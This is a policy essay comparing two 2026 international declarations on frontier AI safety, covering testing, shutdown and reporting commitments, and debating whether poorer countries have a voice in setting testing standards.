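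### Two declarations in the fall of 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers jointly called for tighter control of the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission on September 21. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan as well as Germany, Canada and Australia. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

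The signatories asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. The testing would be mandatory under companies' own protocols, and no signatory promised to pass a law requiring it.

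Companies joined the next effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Late additions may explain part of the difference, since Canada's government said the list was still open, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). They don't explain why the Japanese company Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

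| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Asked to test before release and admit independent evaluators | Promise to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control |
| Governments | Asked to coordinate standards and share incident reports | Promise confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Testing results | No promise to publish | Promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
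| Incident reports | A request to share them | Recognize the value of better reporting, and of exploring a mechanism for it |
| Deadline or penalty | None | None |

The declaration's most specific promise is that developers will be able to shut models down, and it covers training and internal use, which many product laws miss. The promise on independent evaluation is weaker, because developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk, so each developer can decide how much is acceptable.

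In the sentence that may be most useful to adopting states, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A country that formally recognizes a foreign standard could cite this commitment when it asks Anthropic or OpenAI for the evidence behind a certificate. It could not enforce the commitment in court, but refusing so soon after signing would embarrass the companies.

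At least 24 countries signed one declaration or the other. If they all passed the same notice clause, a developer could send every government the same report, and would find it harder to argue that any one government was being unreasonable. The countries could also fund a joint team of 12 people to read safety reports, each paying for half a post.

### Who chooses what to test?

Cooperation on these terms could leave the richest members in charge. Only the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan have led any of the network's three joint tests. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that isn't a high-income economy, and the network has no Latin American members. A country that adopts the network's methods may therefore still be borrowing standards from a small group of countries, though a slightly larger one than before.

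Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act are spreading without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. These frameworks may not fit local conditions or enforcement capacity. For example, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A testing program for cyberattacks and loss of control would leave out all three.

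This is a good argument for not spending the whole AI budget on frontier models, but a weaker one against sharing tests for them. A poor country with few intensive care beds could suffer more than a rich one from the same engineered pandemic. It might reasonably want a stricter limit on what models may do, or it might accept more risk for better medicine or schools. Either way, it has an interest in where the limit is set, which is not a purely technical choice.

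*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups that might write these standards. It rates a small group of aligned countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive body the other way round. It considers the small group best suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models. Speed and expertise are useful there, but differences in values also matter most in setting thresholds, and countries outside the group would have to accept thresholds they didn't help set.

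The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favors a system centered on the United Nations, with wider representation. Its contributors come mostly from Chinese institutions and companies, so it isn't a neutral source for choosing between the two models. A UN body would give small countries a formal voice, but it could take years to agree on a test, and developers could make the test obsolete by then.

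Unequal influence could also make restrictions fall on the wrong countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) warns that limits on freely downloadable models could deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies and foreign rules. These models are among the few that a country without large data centers can run and adapt itself. They do pose a safety risk, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards. But a group that discussed only this risk, and had no members who depend on such models, could easily underestimate how much a restriction would hurt those who do.

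The older arrangements offer some practical remedies. Common Criteria gives countries that issue no certificates a seat on its committee, and ZaZiBoNa has assessors from different countries write the first report. The AI network could let each member choose one test in every joint exercise and cover the cost for members that can't afford to run theirs. Kenya could then test whether a model's safeguards still work when people mix Kiswahili and English in the same sentence, as many Kenyans do.
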